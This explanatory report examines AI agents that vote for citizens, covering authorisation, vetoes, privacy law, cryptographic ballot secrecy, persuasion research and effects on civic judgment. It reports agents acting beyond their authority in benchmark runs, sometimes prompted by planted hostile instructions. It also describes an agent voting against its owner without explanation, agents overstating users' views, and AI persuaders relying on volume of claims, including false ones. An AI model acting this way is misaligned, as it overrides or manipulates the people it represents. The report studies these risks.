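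Agents also exceed their authority. Pochampally cites *AuthorizationBench*, an anonymous 2026 preprint that turned 44 real cases of this into 286 tasks. Agents running on four models acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the setup. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when the material they read contained planted hostile instructions, and less often if they asked the user first. None of the tasks was a vote, but the result suggests that providers can't rely on instructions alone to keep an advanced model within its mandate. This is consistent with the near-perfect scores in tests with explicit rules, because those rules left nothing to interpret.

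A provider can put some of the control in ordinary software outside the model. This software could hold back the ballot until the citizen replies whenever the bill concerns a subject she has reserved, or the agent's confidence is too low for the bill's importance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends running checks in code where code is faster and more reliable, and asking people where their judgment could change the decision. The model would still have to classify the bill and report its own confidence, so the software would catch an agent that ignores its limits but not one that misreads the bill.

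The wording of the agent's question also matters. When models in DelegationBench asked a simple permission question and received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action", they acted in 97.5% of cases. When they had asked about timing, they acted after the same reply only a third of the time. A citizen who taps "yes" when her agent asks "Should I vote for the bill or wait for the amended text?" hasn't told it which to do.

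### Previews and vetoes

With a preview, the agent shows the citizen how it plans to vote and gives her some time, perhaps two days, to stop it. The main choice is what happens if she doesn't respond. If the agent votes anyway, the result is the same as without a preview. If it waits for her approval, she casts no vote. Waiting is better for votes she considers important, because she would rather miss one than have it go to the wrong side. For routine votes, waiting would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

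Reviewing 200 planned votes at a minute each takes more than three hours, and citizens may not keep it up. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that people can get used to approving requests, misunderstand the risk, or rubber-stamp a recommendation that the agent presents confidently. It adds that favourable tests of one system don't show whether frequent approvals remain an effective form of supervision over long periods or with many requests. A provider could test this by occasionally showing a citizen a planned vote that contradicts her profile and counting how often she notices. The provider would have to ensure that the agent never cast the false vote.

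In the simulated legislature at Stanford, the students had no veto. Each student's agent received 100 tokens and voted on three shareholder proposals, which the teachers had chosen because they divided the class most. The agents could make public statements and pay one another to change their votes. Students watched the negotiations on one screen and their own agent's reasoning on another, but they could not edit, redirect or stop anything. Once an agent had accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote, so the agent could not back out.

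One agent voted against its owner's preferences on every proposal, made no deals and gave no clear reason. She watched but could not work out what had gone wrong. Hall and his colleagues, in the account that Poets&Quants for Execs also published, say that running an agent without tools to monitor its reasoning is like giving your proxy to a stranger and walking away.

That agent's three wrong votes could have been ordinary errors. If agents were as accurate as in the class's earlier test and their errors were independent, about one in 18 would get all three votes wrong, or one or two in a class of thirty. Better monitoring might have revealed the cause, but only a veto would have kept the agent from miscasting her votes.

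A veto would have been hard to use in that chamber, because the software updated every three seconds. It would also have interfered with bargaining, because agents can't rely on a deal if an owner can cancel a vote that has been sold. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The owner said this matched his preferences better than any other part of the exercise, though Hall and his colleagues allow that it may have been a fluke. An owner reviewing one vote at a time might have stopped the sale, because it would have looked like a betrayal. A limit set in advance, such as "never trade your vote on this proposal", would suit a negotiation better than a veto.

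### Reports and corrections

Fulay and colleagues want AI representatives to notify shareholders of each vote as it happens and explain it. Shareholders could then add context or correct a misunderstanding before the next vote. They hope that explanations, especially of unexpected votes, would draw investors into company affairs, but they also warn that people may disengage if they leave everything to the agent. They call for research on how to write these explanations without unduly persuading the reader. A citizen who reads a good argument for her agent's vote may adopt the agent's position instead of correcting it.

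Habermolt's users could edit everything their agents produced, and weekly emails flagged doubtful actions. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only 8 ever revised an opinion. Low and colleagues also report that 82% of opinions never changed. Agents may have made some of the changes to the other 18%, since they could update opinions themselves.

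The 83 users who changed nothing were not necessarily satisfied. Some may have ignored the emails, and others may not have cared, because the deliberations had no consequences. Low and Duys initially designed revision as an afterthought, but concluded that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing their views or combining them faithfully. The platform could estimate how many mistakes went uncorrected by paying a random sample of users to review a random sample of their agents' opinions.

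The emails could also miss errors that began in the interview, when an agent misunderstood its user and stored the wrong view. A language model chose which action to highlight by comparing each one with the agent's memory of the user, so an opinion that repeated the mistake would look faithful. To catch such errors, the email would sometimes have to show the user a sentence from the memory itself.

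A small set of 15 complaints shows what users wanted to fix, although about half followed a one-off reminder to review risky actions. Users often found that the agent had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second position to the one the agent had taken, and one couldn't understand the expert prose written in their name. Habermolt may have encouraged the overstatement by instructing agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however".

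Correcting an agent through conversation didn't always work. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. The 15 complaints led to nine saved revisions, two of which included substantial text that the user had added by hand.

Most corrections also updated the agent's memory, so its later opinions could reflect them. But they did not change the opinions it had already given in similar deliberations. The user had to find and fix each of those separately, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. Low and colleagues recommend dividing the memory into pieces and recording which contributions each piece influenced. The platform could then show the user every opinion that relied on a faulty piece.

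They also suggest asking users whether the agent got something wrong or they have changed their mind. The answer determines what should happen to earlier votes. If a citizen has changed her mind, her agent's past votes were still right when it cast them, but if the agent misunderstood her, they may all have been wrong. On Habermolt, an edit triggers a recount, but in a binding election the count is over, so a list of the affected votes would help her only with ballots that are still open and with any claim for redress.

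### Withdrawal and liquid democracy

A citizen who has lost confidence in her agent can withdraw its mandate. Asking the provider to delete her profile is a separate request, since she might stop the agent for one election and use it again in the next. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* handled the two requests separately. Participants could have their agent's description edited or deleted at any time, and had a month to withdraw from that stage of the research.

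Revocable delegation between people has a longer record. In liquid democracy, a voter can vote directly or delegate to another voter, who can pass on all the votes they hold to a third. Voters can take their vote back at any time. Kling and colleagues analysed the complete records, from August 2010 to November 2013, of the Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback, then the largest such platform. The records contain almost 500,000 votes and 14,964 delegations.

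These delegates did not closely match the members they represented. Before a delegation, the delegate and the delegating member had agreed on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two random members. Kling and colleagues infer that members didn't choose delegates mainly for shared political views. Delegates voted on more issues than the members who delegated to them, so members may have wanted someone diligent. An AI agent that matched its owner's votes 80% of the time would be a closer match than these human delegates, though members may not have been looking for a close match.

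A few delegates became very powerful. Only 38 people ever held more than 100 delegations, but about 15% of the results would have been different without delegated votes. On average, the powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided alone. Kling and colleagues credit members' careful choice of delegates, the fact that votes were public, and the risk of losing delegations immediately. The study did not test these explanations separately, so it can't show how much recall contributed. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) notes that responsible behaviour by powerful delegates doesn't refute the case for distributing power more evenly. Delegations on LiquidFeedback became more concentrated over time, and many members stopped using the site after a dispute about whether the system was democratic.

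AI could increase this concentration if citizens delegated to whichever agent seemed most knowledgeable. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable agent might collect votes from many people, including votes that others had delegated to them. It cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups did worse than when everyone voted. One proof shows that if voters choose delegates using only local information, no method can guarantee improving some decisions without making others worse, but later theoretical work found such harm unlikely under realistic assumptions. These results concern questions with a right answer that some voters are more likely to know, so they apply more to trustees than to agents that copy their owners' opinions.

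Giving each citizen a personal agent prevents any one agent from collecting votes, but it also makes supervision harder to share. On LiquidFeedback, anyone could inspect a powerful delegate's votes, so one attentive member could warn a hundred others to withdraw their delegations. A personal agent casts a single vote, and usually only its owner has a reason to check it. Providers could restore some shared supervision by looking for patterns in the corrections they receive. If several citizens report that their agents misread the same bill, the provider could hold back the votes not yet cast on it and ask those agents' owners to check them.

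## How political profiles stay private and votes stay secret

A provider that searches citizens' corrections for patterns will learn a good deal about their politics, and it may already store their profiles. A profile reveals more than a ballot because it can contain a citizen's reasons, her doubts and what might change her mind. Anyone with a copy could also ask a language model to predict from it how she would vote next year, or whether she would join a strike.

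Even agents built from long interviews make mistakes, so some of the predictions would be wrong. Wrong predictions can still do harm if they leak, because an employer who wrongly concludes that a worker would strike may treat her just as badly as one who is right.

| Who obtains the profile | How | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | It stores the profile to run the agent | Sell predictions to a campaign, or find the citizens whose votes a small change to the model would switch |
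| Employer | It offers the agent as a benefit, or manages the device | Find out who would support a union before the union holds a ballot |
| Family member | They share a device or know the password | Rewrite the profile, or punish the citizen for what it contains |
| State | It runs the agents, buys the data or obtains a court order | List likely opponents before they have done anything |
| Intruder | They break into the provider's servers | Blackmail people, or work out whose votes are cheapest to buy |

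### Data protection law

Article 9(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Baker McKenzie quotes in a guide to recent rulings, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies. This rule clearly covers an interview about taxes and immigration.

A political profile that the provider infers from someone's reading probably falls under Article 9 of the GDPR too. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 on a Lithuanian requirement to publish declarations of interests online. A declaration could name the person's partner and so reveal their sexual orientation. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reports that the Lithuanian court's question also covered political opinions. According to Inside Privacy, the Court held that Article 9 covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including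 political views. Mondaq adds that this includes facts that have to be worked out by deduction or cross-referencing. An agent that infers a citizen's politics from her newsletters makes that kind of deduction. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct, so a provider can't avoid it by arguing that its guesses are unreliable.

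Most providers would rely on the exception for explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A citizen would therefore have to know what the profile contains, who can read it and which company runs the model. The provider should ask separately before using her interview to train other models, and she should be able to refuse without losing her agent. A city that gave every resident an agent by default could not rely on consent, because silence does not count as consent under the GDPR. Consent given to a public authority is also unlikely to count as freely given, so the city would probably need a law that gave it another basis for using the data.

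A citizen's consent also does not cover what she reveals about other people. She may tell her interviewer how her brother votes and why they argue about it. His opinions have the same protection as hers, but he has not agreed to share them. A provider could instruct the agent to leave other people's politics out of the profile, though the agent would then have less information about her reasons.

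Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It is unclear whether this covers a vote cast by an AI agent, because one ballot rarely changes the citizen's legal position, but casting it uses up a legal right. If the article does apply, explicit consent can permit the decision, provided that the citizen can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. Contesting a vote after the count would achieve little, so these safeguards would have to be available before the ballot becomes final.

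California offers weaker protection than the GDPR. The California Consumer Privacy Act's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership, but not political opinions as such. Even for listed information, the Act mostly lets people limit how a company uses it after collecting it, whereas the GDPR prohibits processing it without a valid exception. Californians can ask a company what it has inferred about them and ask it to delete information it collected from them. However, the Act covers only businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data, so it may not cover a small provider.

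### Whether political anonymity still matters

Lavi thinks privacy is a manageable problem for voting agents. She points out that armies and financial institutions run on digital systems and have largely contained the risks with good security. She also argues that people want political anonymity less than they used to, since they post their views online and carry recording devices everywhere. She thinks the need for anonymity may even disappear, because it comes from fear of powerful antidemocratic regimes, and her model would distribute power among citizens.

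Votes need more secrecy than payments, which limits the comparison with finance. A bank keeps outsiders away from its records, but it has to know which customer made which payment so that it can correct mistakes. In an election, who cast which vote has to stay hidden even from the people who run it, so better protection against intruders isn't enough.

Secrecy has to cover everyone, because if voters could opt out, an employer could ask them to, and a refusal would look like an admission. Lavi is probably right that many people are happy to publish their politics, but posting an opinion doesn't prove how someone voted, and people can choose what to post. Those who need secrecy most, such as a worker whose boss supports the other side, are the least likely to post.

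Her last argument is the easiest to test, because DAOs already distribute formal power among their members and usually publish their votes. *State of Private Voting 2026*, by the Shutter Network project and PSE, a team that builds privacy tools for the Ethereum blockchain, describes what can go wrong when votes are public. Members can see who is ahead and join the likely winner, or large token holders can wait until the last moment and reverse the result. Members who vote against influential people risk losing opportunities. Buyers can also pay for votes, because they can check how people voted.

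Vote buying is already a substantial business in DAOs. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the market around Curve, a financial platform, is worth more than $250 million. It also reports that LobbyFi, a vote-buying service, controls 8–14% of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, another blockchain project. DAOs differ from Lavi's model because they distribute voting power by tokens rather than equally. But these problems can arise without an antidemocratic regime, and giving every citizen an equal vote wouldn't remove buyers, employers or domineering relatives.

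The evidence on what people want is more favourable to Lavi. PSE has not seen strong demand for private voting from DAOs, and some DAO members like to see how others vote. But more than 850 DAOs have used a Shutter tool that hides votes until voting ends. This prevents people from following the early leader, but the tool reveals every vote afterwards, so a vote buyer can still check how someone voted and pay them.

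### Checking a vote without being able to prove it

A citizen needs to check that her agent voted as she wanted. But if she can show others the evidence, she can sell her vote, and a relative or employer can demand to see the evidence. Cryptographers call a voting system receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted. Coercion resistance is a stronger property that also protects a voter when a coercer gives her orders before or during the vote.

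Breckenridge and colleagues' model of bribery shows why receipts matter so much. In the model, a voter who opposes a proposal will take a bribe to support it if

$$\alpha b \ge \Delta U$$

Here $b$ is the bribe, and $\alpha$ is how much more likely she is to receive it if she votes as told. $U$ is what defeating the proposal is worth to her, and $\Delta$ is the chance that her vote decides the result. Suppose defeat is worth $5,000 to her and her vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. If she can produce a receipt, $\alpha$ is 1 and a $5 bribe is enough. If the buyer can see only the total, and voting as told raises her chance of being paid by five percentage points, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the bribe has to be $100.

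The model leaves out conscience, so it probably underestimates what many people would charge. It still shows why a stolen profile is useful to a buyer, who could estimate $U$ from it and approach only the people who care least.

Human delegates in DAOs present a similar conflict, because they can promise one thing and do another if their votes are secret. PSE suggests that members should keep their privacy while delegates vote in public, as MPs usually do. This doesn't work for an agent that represents only one person, because publishing its vote would reveal that person's. A system could instead show each vote only to the person it represents, but PSE compared twelve private voting systems and found none that supports this for delegates.

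Estonia's internet voting system offers a partial solution for people who vote themselves. For a short time after voting, a voter can use her phone to check which choice the server recorded. She can also vote again, and only her last vote counts, so someone who watches her check an earlier vote can't be sure it will stand. An agent's provider could offer the same brief check and the option to replace a vote.

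Another option is a designated-verifier proof, which convinces the citizen but nobody else, because she could have forged it with her own private key. If her agent proves to her that it voted no, she can forge an equally convincing proof that it voted yes. This protects her from a vote buyer who asks for evidence later, but not from someone who controls her device and sees the genuine proof arrive.

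The agent's other records could undo these protections. Anyone who reads a voter's inbox could find evidence in an email saying "I voted against the housing plan" or a notice that she has replaced the vote. It would be safer for the agent to show votes only when she asks and to let her delete or change its log, but she would then lose a reliable record to support complaints.

Profiles also make coercion last longer. In a polling booth, a woman can ignore her husband's orders, and he has to trust what she tells him. If he makes her write his opinions into her agent's profile and checks it every month, he influences every later vote. She could secretly replace each vote, but with 200 votes a year, that would take up the time the agent was supposed to save. A provider could let her keep a second profile behind a different password, although a husband who had heard of this feature might demand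 both passwords.

### How MACI lets a voter replace a vote

MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, makes a voter's evidence unreliable by letting her cancel a vote without anyone else noticing. Buterin proposed it in 2019, and PSE developed it. Suppose a man pays Alice to vote yes:

1. Alice registers a voting key, which she uses to sign her votes.
2. She signs a yes vote, encrypts it so that only a coordinator can read it, and publishes it on the blockchain. She can show the buyer exactly what she sent.
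3. Before voting closes, she sends further encrypted messages that change her key, cancel the yes vote and vote no. The buyer can't read them.
4. The coordinator decrypts the messages and counts only the valid votes. It publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the coordinator followed the rules without seeing individual votes.

A citizen whose agent has gone wrong could also change her key to cancel the agent's vote and shut the agent out in one step, as long as the poll is still open. PSE's *MACI Key Change* describes the feature as a remedy for voters whose key has been stolen or who want to revoke past actions. MACI has no delegation feature, so someone would have to build voting by agents on top of it.

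MACI's main weakness is its coordinator. According to *MACI research problems*, a post on PSE's forum, the coordinator can decrypt every vote, tell a vote buyer which voters cheated him, or refuse to finish the count, but it can't secretly drop votes or publish a false total. Buterin accepted from the start, in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, that resistance to collusion depends on an honest operator.

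Selling the key itself is harder to prevent, and *MACI v3 Design proposal* acknowledges that key changes don't solve the problem. If Alice hands over her key as soon as she registers, the buyer can change it before she does and lock her out. A citizen who gives her key to a voting agent does the same thing as one who sells it, so a system that stops people from handing their keys to buyers may also stop them from handing their keys to agents. One compromise is to let citizens cancel any agent's vote in person, with an identity document, because a distant buyer would find that hard to supervise.

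In PSE's comparison, MACI is one of only four systems that fully resist coercion. PSE built MACI and one other system on the list, so it was partly judging its own work. The MACI developers' code repository was archived on 19 August 2026, according to *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*, so anyone who adopts MACI may have to maintain it themselves.

### Totals that reveal individual votes

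When votes have different weights, published totals can reveal how someone voted even if ballots are secret. If a member holds 400 tokens and the losing side received only 300 in total, that member must have voted with the winners. Exact totals reveal even more because token balances often run to 18 decimal places, so there may be only one way to divide the voters into groups that add up to the published figures.

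Breckenridge and colleagues tested both methods on 3,844 past proposals from 31 DAOs. The real votes were public, so the researchers could hide these votes, try to recover them from the totals and each voter's weight, and check the results. They identified at least one person's vote on 81.0% of proposals and everyone's on 29.2%. They recovered every vote on about 90% of proposals with 45 or fewer voters.

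A fund that weights the votes of its investors' agents by the money invested could leak votes in the same way, but only to someone who knows how much each investor holds. That information is public on a blockchain. It usually isn't public in a mutual fund, but the fund's own staff would have it.

The researchers propose adding a small random amount to the published totals while always naming the true winner. In their model, this raised the cost of bribing voters by an average factor of 3.5 across 2,503 proposals. The results cover only yes-or-no votes in which everyone takes part. Members would have to accept slightly inaccurate totals, which some might find suspicious after a close vote. In an election where every vote counts equally, the total reveals how individuals voted only in special cases, such as a unanimous result.

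### Where the agent runs

The voting system protects the ballot, but the agent still has to read the profile somewhere. Four techniques can limit who else reads it.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Whom the citizen still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on her own device | The profile and the agent's reasoning | The provider and anyone who breaks into its servers | The makers of the device and software, and anyone who can unlock it |
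| Secure hardware | The profile and the model's work on it | Whoever operates the computer | The chip's maker, and whoever checked the software |
| Computation split between parties | Profiles or ballots | Each party on its own | Enough of the parties not to combine what they hold |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The data behind a claim | Whoever checks the claim | Whoever holds the data to make the proof, and whoever decided what it must show |

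Running the agent on a citizen's own device is the simplest of these options, and the GDPR may not apply to her if she keeps her profile for purely personal use. But phones and laptops can run only fairly small models, which may misread a long bill. A profile stored on her device is also the most exposed to someone she lives with.

Secure hardware allows a larger model to run in a data centre. A secure chip keeps a program and its data in a sealed area that even the computer's operator can't read, and it can prove to outsiders which program is running. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* notes that an attacker can't change an agent's code or take its key while this protection works, but that sophisticated attacks may break the protection and that it can slow the program down.

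The same hardware can help vote buyers. A citizen could lock her voting key inside a program that always votes as the buyer directs, and the chip would prove to the buyer that she had done so. *Bribery-Resistant Voting Schemes for Smart Contracts* includes a warning that buyers may not need special hardware, because a small computation split between parties could probably serve the same purpose. A provider that offers citizens proof of which instructions their agents follow must therefore ensure that nobody else can use that proof.

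Several parties can split a computation so that each holds a scrambled share of the data and they calculate the result together without any of them seeing the whole. A group working this way could replace MACI's single coordinator. Morgana Proofs' *Design considerations* describes such a version, which takes much more computation and so moves a lot of the work to voters' own devices.

Interfold, a voting protocol that Buterin endorsed in 2026, also relies on a committee and computes on votes while they remain encrypted. The Defiant reports that Interfold's combination of encryption and proofs can so far only add votes, because multiplication takes too much computation. A language model performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word, so these methods are much closer to being able to count agents' votes privately than to being able to run the agents privately.

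A zero-knowledge proof could show that an approved model read the citizen's profile and produced the vote, without revealing either the profile or the vote. It would not show that the profile was accurate, or anything else its designers left out. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting* reports such gaps in its own experimental voting system. A voter with modified software could vote twice because the proof didn't tie each voter to a single ballot. The coordinator could also choose which ballots to count and still produce a valid proof. Although the ballots were encrypted, a voter could save the random numbers used in the encryption and reveal them to a vote buyer to prove how they voted.

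None of the twelve systems PSE compared would withstand attack by a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Blockchains keep encrypted votes indefinitely, so people could learn decades later how their neighbours voted.

### Buterin's sealed model

Buterin has also suggested using personal models for decisions that depend on secret information, such as internal disputes or pay. Organisations usually leave these to a few powerful people because they can't show everyone the evidence. According to crypto.news, he proposes that each member submit a personal model to a "black box" built from secure hardware and split computation. The model would read the evidence and output only its judgment. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the members anonymous.

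This would protect the member's profile from the organisation and the organisation's secrets from the member. But she could not check whether her model had made a good judgment, because she would not be allowed to see the information it had used. She could test the model beforehand on invented cases, or let an independent reviewer inside the sealed system compare its judgment with her profile.

Even a single yes-or-no vote can leak confidential information. A member could submit a model with instructions to vote yes only if the director earns more than $200,000, and then learn the answer from its vote. If twenty members asked different questions, they could work out the salary quite precisely. The votes would also reveal something about the members if anyone could link them to names, since twenty yes-or-no votes have more than a million possible combinations and few people would share the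 same one. The box should therefore publish only a combined result and accept only models that the organisation has checked for planted instructions. The check would also have to happen inside the box, or the organisation could read the profiles.

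## What delegation does to a citizen's own judgment

Encryption and a secret ballot can keep employers, relatives and vote buyers from interfering in a citizen's politics, but her agent still talks to her, and it might change what she thinks when it interviews her, explains bills or reports how it voted. It might also leave her so little to decide that she loses the skill and the motive to decide for herself. The agent could keep her in practice by arguing with her about every bill, but that would give it many chances to influence her, and never contacting her would remove the practice along with the influence.

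### How far a conversation can change a view

The best evidence on influence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

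| Persuader | Shift towards the policy, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

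The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with no delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

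In a follow-up with the same participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This decay gives a citizen limited protection, because a voting agent can act on her opinion while the effect is strongest. Suppose a woman rates a housing plan at 45 out of 100, and her agent's explanation moves her to 58. The agent records that she supports the plan. If she follows the average in the experiment, her rating will fall to about 47 within a year, but her profile will still list her as a supporter and the agent will keep voting that way. A provider could avoid this by recording her view before the agent explains anything and asking her again some weeks later before treating a new view as settled.

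### What carries over to a personal agent

Researchers instructed the models in these experiments to persuade people, and an honest provider would not give a voting agent that instruction. An agent's ordinary explanations will therefore probably influence people less per conversation. They may still have some effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on chatbots that shifted people's political views without any instruction to persuade. AI also outperformed human persuaders by a wider margin among people who knew less about the issue, and citizens are likely to know little about the bills they leave to an agent.

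In other respects the experiments may understate the risk. Each participant talked to an unfamiliar partner, while a citizen may come to trust an agent she has used for years. She would know that it is an AI, which the participants were not told, but studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people stop listening.

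A personal agent also has a detailed profile of its user, and the evidence on whether this would help it persuade them is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with a 2025 study that found only small effects from personalisation. Since presenting a large amount of information works on almost everyone, a provider that wanted to move opinion might not need the profile, because it could have its agents explain one side of a bill more fully.

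Influence of this kind would make an agent look more accurate. Suppose an agent agrees with its owner on 70 of 100 questions in January and on 80 in December. It may have learned more about her, or she may have adopted its positions. The provider could check whose answers changed. If the agent's answers stayed the same and hers moved towards them, learning can't explain the increase in agreement. To rule out changes caused by the news, the provider would need a comparison group of citizens whose agents had voted without explaining anything.

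### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some voters already ask general chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, it pointed her to their voter guides. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for political advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

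The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the general election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Euronews, 2025). The authority built these profiles from the statements used by two established voting-advice websites (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026) and asked each chatbot for its top three parties.

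The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. The announcement names ten parties, and each party had the same number of profiles, so accurate advice would have put those two first in at most a fifth of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended some of the other parties, including the Christian Democrats, even to a voter whose answers matched that party exactly.

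Right-wing profiles mostly went to the PVV, so a general lean to the left can't explain this result. The authority describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which two prominent parties absorb everyone on their side and the centre disappears. Researchers in Denmark tested several leading models on a candidate questionnaire from the 2022 election, and all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

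The Dutch profiles resemble what a voting agent would store, so an agent that had to choose a party could make the same mistake. An agent voting on a bill may avoid it, because it doesn't have to match its owner to a party. A simple remedy for party elections is to have the agent pass the citizen's answers to an established voting-advice website and show her the result. The authority points out that voters, researchers and journalists can check how those websites work.

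Neither test measured whether anyone followed the advice, so they show that chatbots can mislead voters but not how often they do. Regulation is also incomplete. The Dutch authority wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said national law did not yet give it sufficient means to regulate general chatbots used in this way. It said it would also talk to their providers and raise public awareness.

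### Discussion without the citizen

Deliberative democrats hold that citizens should reach decisions by exchanging reasons, and that discussion is supposed to change people's minds. They would object even to an agent that never influenced its owner, because a citizen who sends an agent misses the discussion that could change her mind.

Suppose a man opposes a new housing block and sends his agent to an online discussion. A nurse's agent explains that she commutes two hours because she can't afford to live nearby. If the man's agent sticks to his recorded opinion, nobody who could be persuaded has heard the nurse's argument. If the agent changes its vote, his vote supports a plan he still opposes, for reasons he has never heard. The agent could avoid both problems by bringing him the argument and asking what he thinks, but then he has to take part after all.

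Low and colleagues accept that Habermolt leaves most of this change of mind to its agents. Users might still change their views after reading the winning statement or a summary of what their agent contributed. Their edits to their opinions can't show whether this happens, because the deliberation, something read elsewhere or the passage of time could have influenced them. A randomised trial could separate these causes. The platform could survey users on a question, then randomly assign some to take part themselves and others to send only their agents. It could show half of the second group the result before surveying everybody again.

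The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object more broadly in their 2024 paper *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce, so automating them loses something even when the output is right. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but see a use for them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

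On this view, even an agent that represented its owner perfectly would be a poor substitute for the owner. The argument is strong for a town meeting or a referendum on the constitution, but weaker for the two hundredth bill of the year, since a citizen who votes on fishing quotas without reading the text isn't doing much that is valuable in itself.

Personal agents could also leave citizens with less to discuss. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns that when AI tailors an argument to each voter, voters no longer share the same facts or a common debate. He adds that short summaries of complex laws can make people feel informed when they have missed the trade-offs. His article is about campaigns for citizens' initiatives and offers scenarios rather than measurements, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results give his second point some support. In the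 conversations they studied, people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

Altman proposes requiring a period of public debate after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. Such a rule would matter more with voting agents, because a government that can collect a million votes overnight has no practical reason to wait. A provider could also give all its users the same description of a bill, with the arguments for and against, and limit personalization to a separate note on how the bill relates to each user's views.

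### Whether people lose the skill

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether people who hand their votes to an agent become worse at deciding. Hardly anyone has used such an agent long enough for researchers to tell, and the votes agents have cast so far have had few consequences.

Those who expect delegation to weaken citizens' judgment argue that people learn political judgment by exercising it. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, draw on a tradition that locates citizenship in everyday roles that carry responsibilities, such as teacher, supervisor or neighbour. Someone who has to vote on a school's budget finds out what is in it and meets the people it affects. Their experiments can't show that citizens lose this ability, because they examined how three small, older language models represent civic ideas and did not study people.

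Citizens who delegate may lose the motivation to study the issues before they lose the skill to judge them. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so people who read up on the issues mostly do it from interest or a sense of duty. An agent might relieve them of that duty. Few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents, which fits this explanation, but nobody measured how interested they were before they had agents.

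If delegation does weaken a citizen's judgment, her agent will also represent her less well. Once she stops following politics, she can't easily tell when the agent has misread a bill. She also stops forming the opinions it is supposed to copy, so its profile of her goes out of date and it relies more on the base model's defaults. When it asks her something, she may know little about the subject beyond what it has told her. Its votes could then match her views on nearly everything without reflecting any judgment of her own.

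A trial could test this by offering agents to a random half of the people who want one and making the rest wait a year. Researchers would then compare the groups' political knowledge, their turnout in votes that agents can't cast, and how well they spot a planted error in a bill's description.

### Which replies meet which objection

Defenders of voting agents can point out that most people already delegate nearly every political decision to parties and officials, which is a good answer to the claim that delegation in itself destroys judgment. If an agent takes over decisions that a legislature makes now, its owner loses no practice, because she wasn't making them. But she still votes in elections under representative government, and an agent that also chose her party would take away the one political decision she regularly makes. The comparison with parties also does little to address the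 worry that an agent could influence its owner's opinions. Parties try to persuade voters too, but they do it in public, where opponents and journalists can answer them, and a voter knows that a party's leaflet isn't a record of her own opinions.

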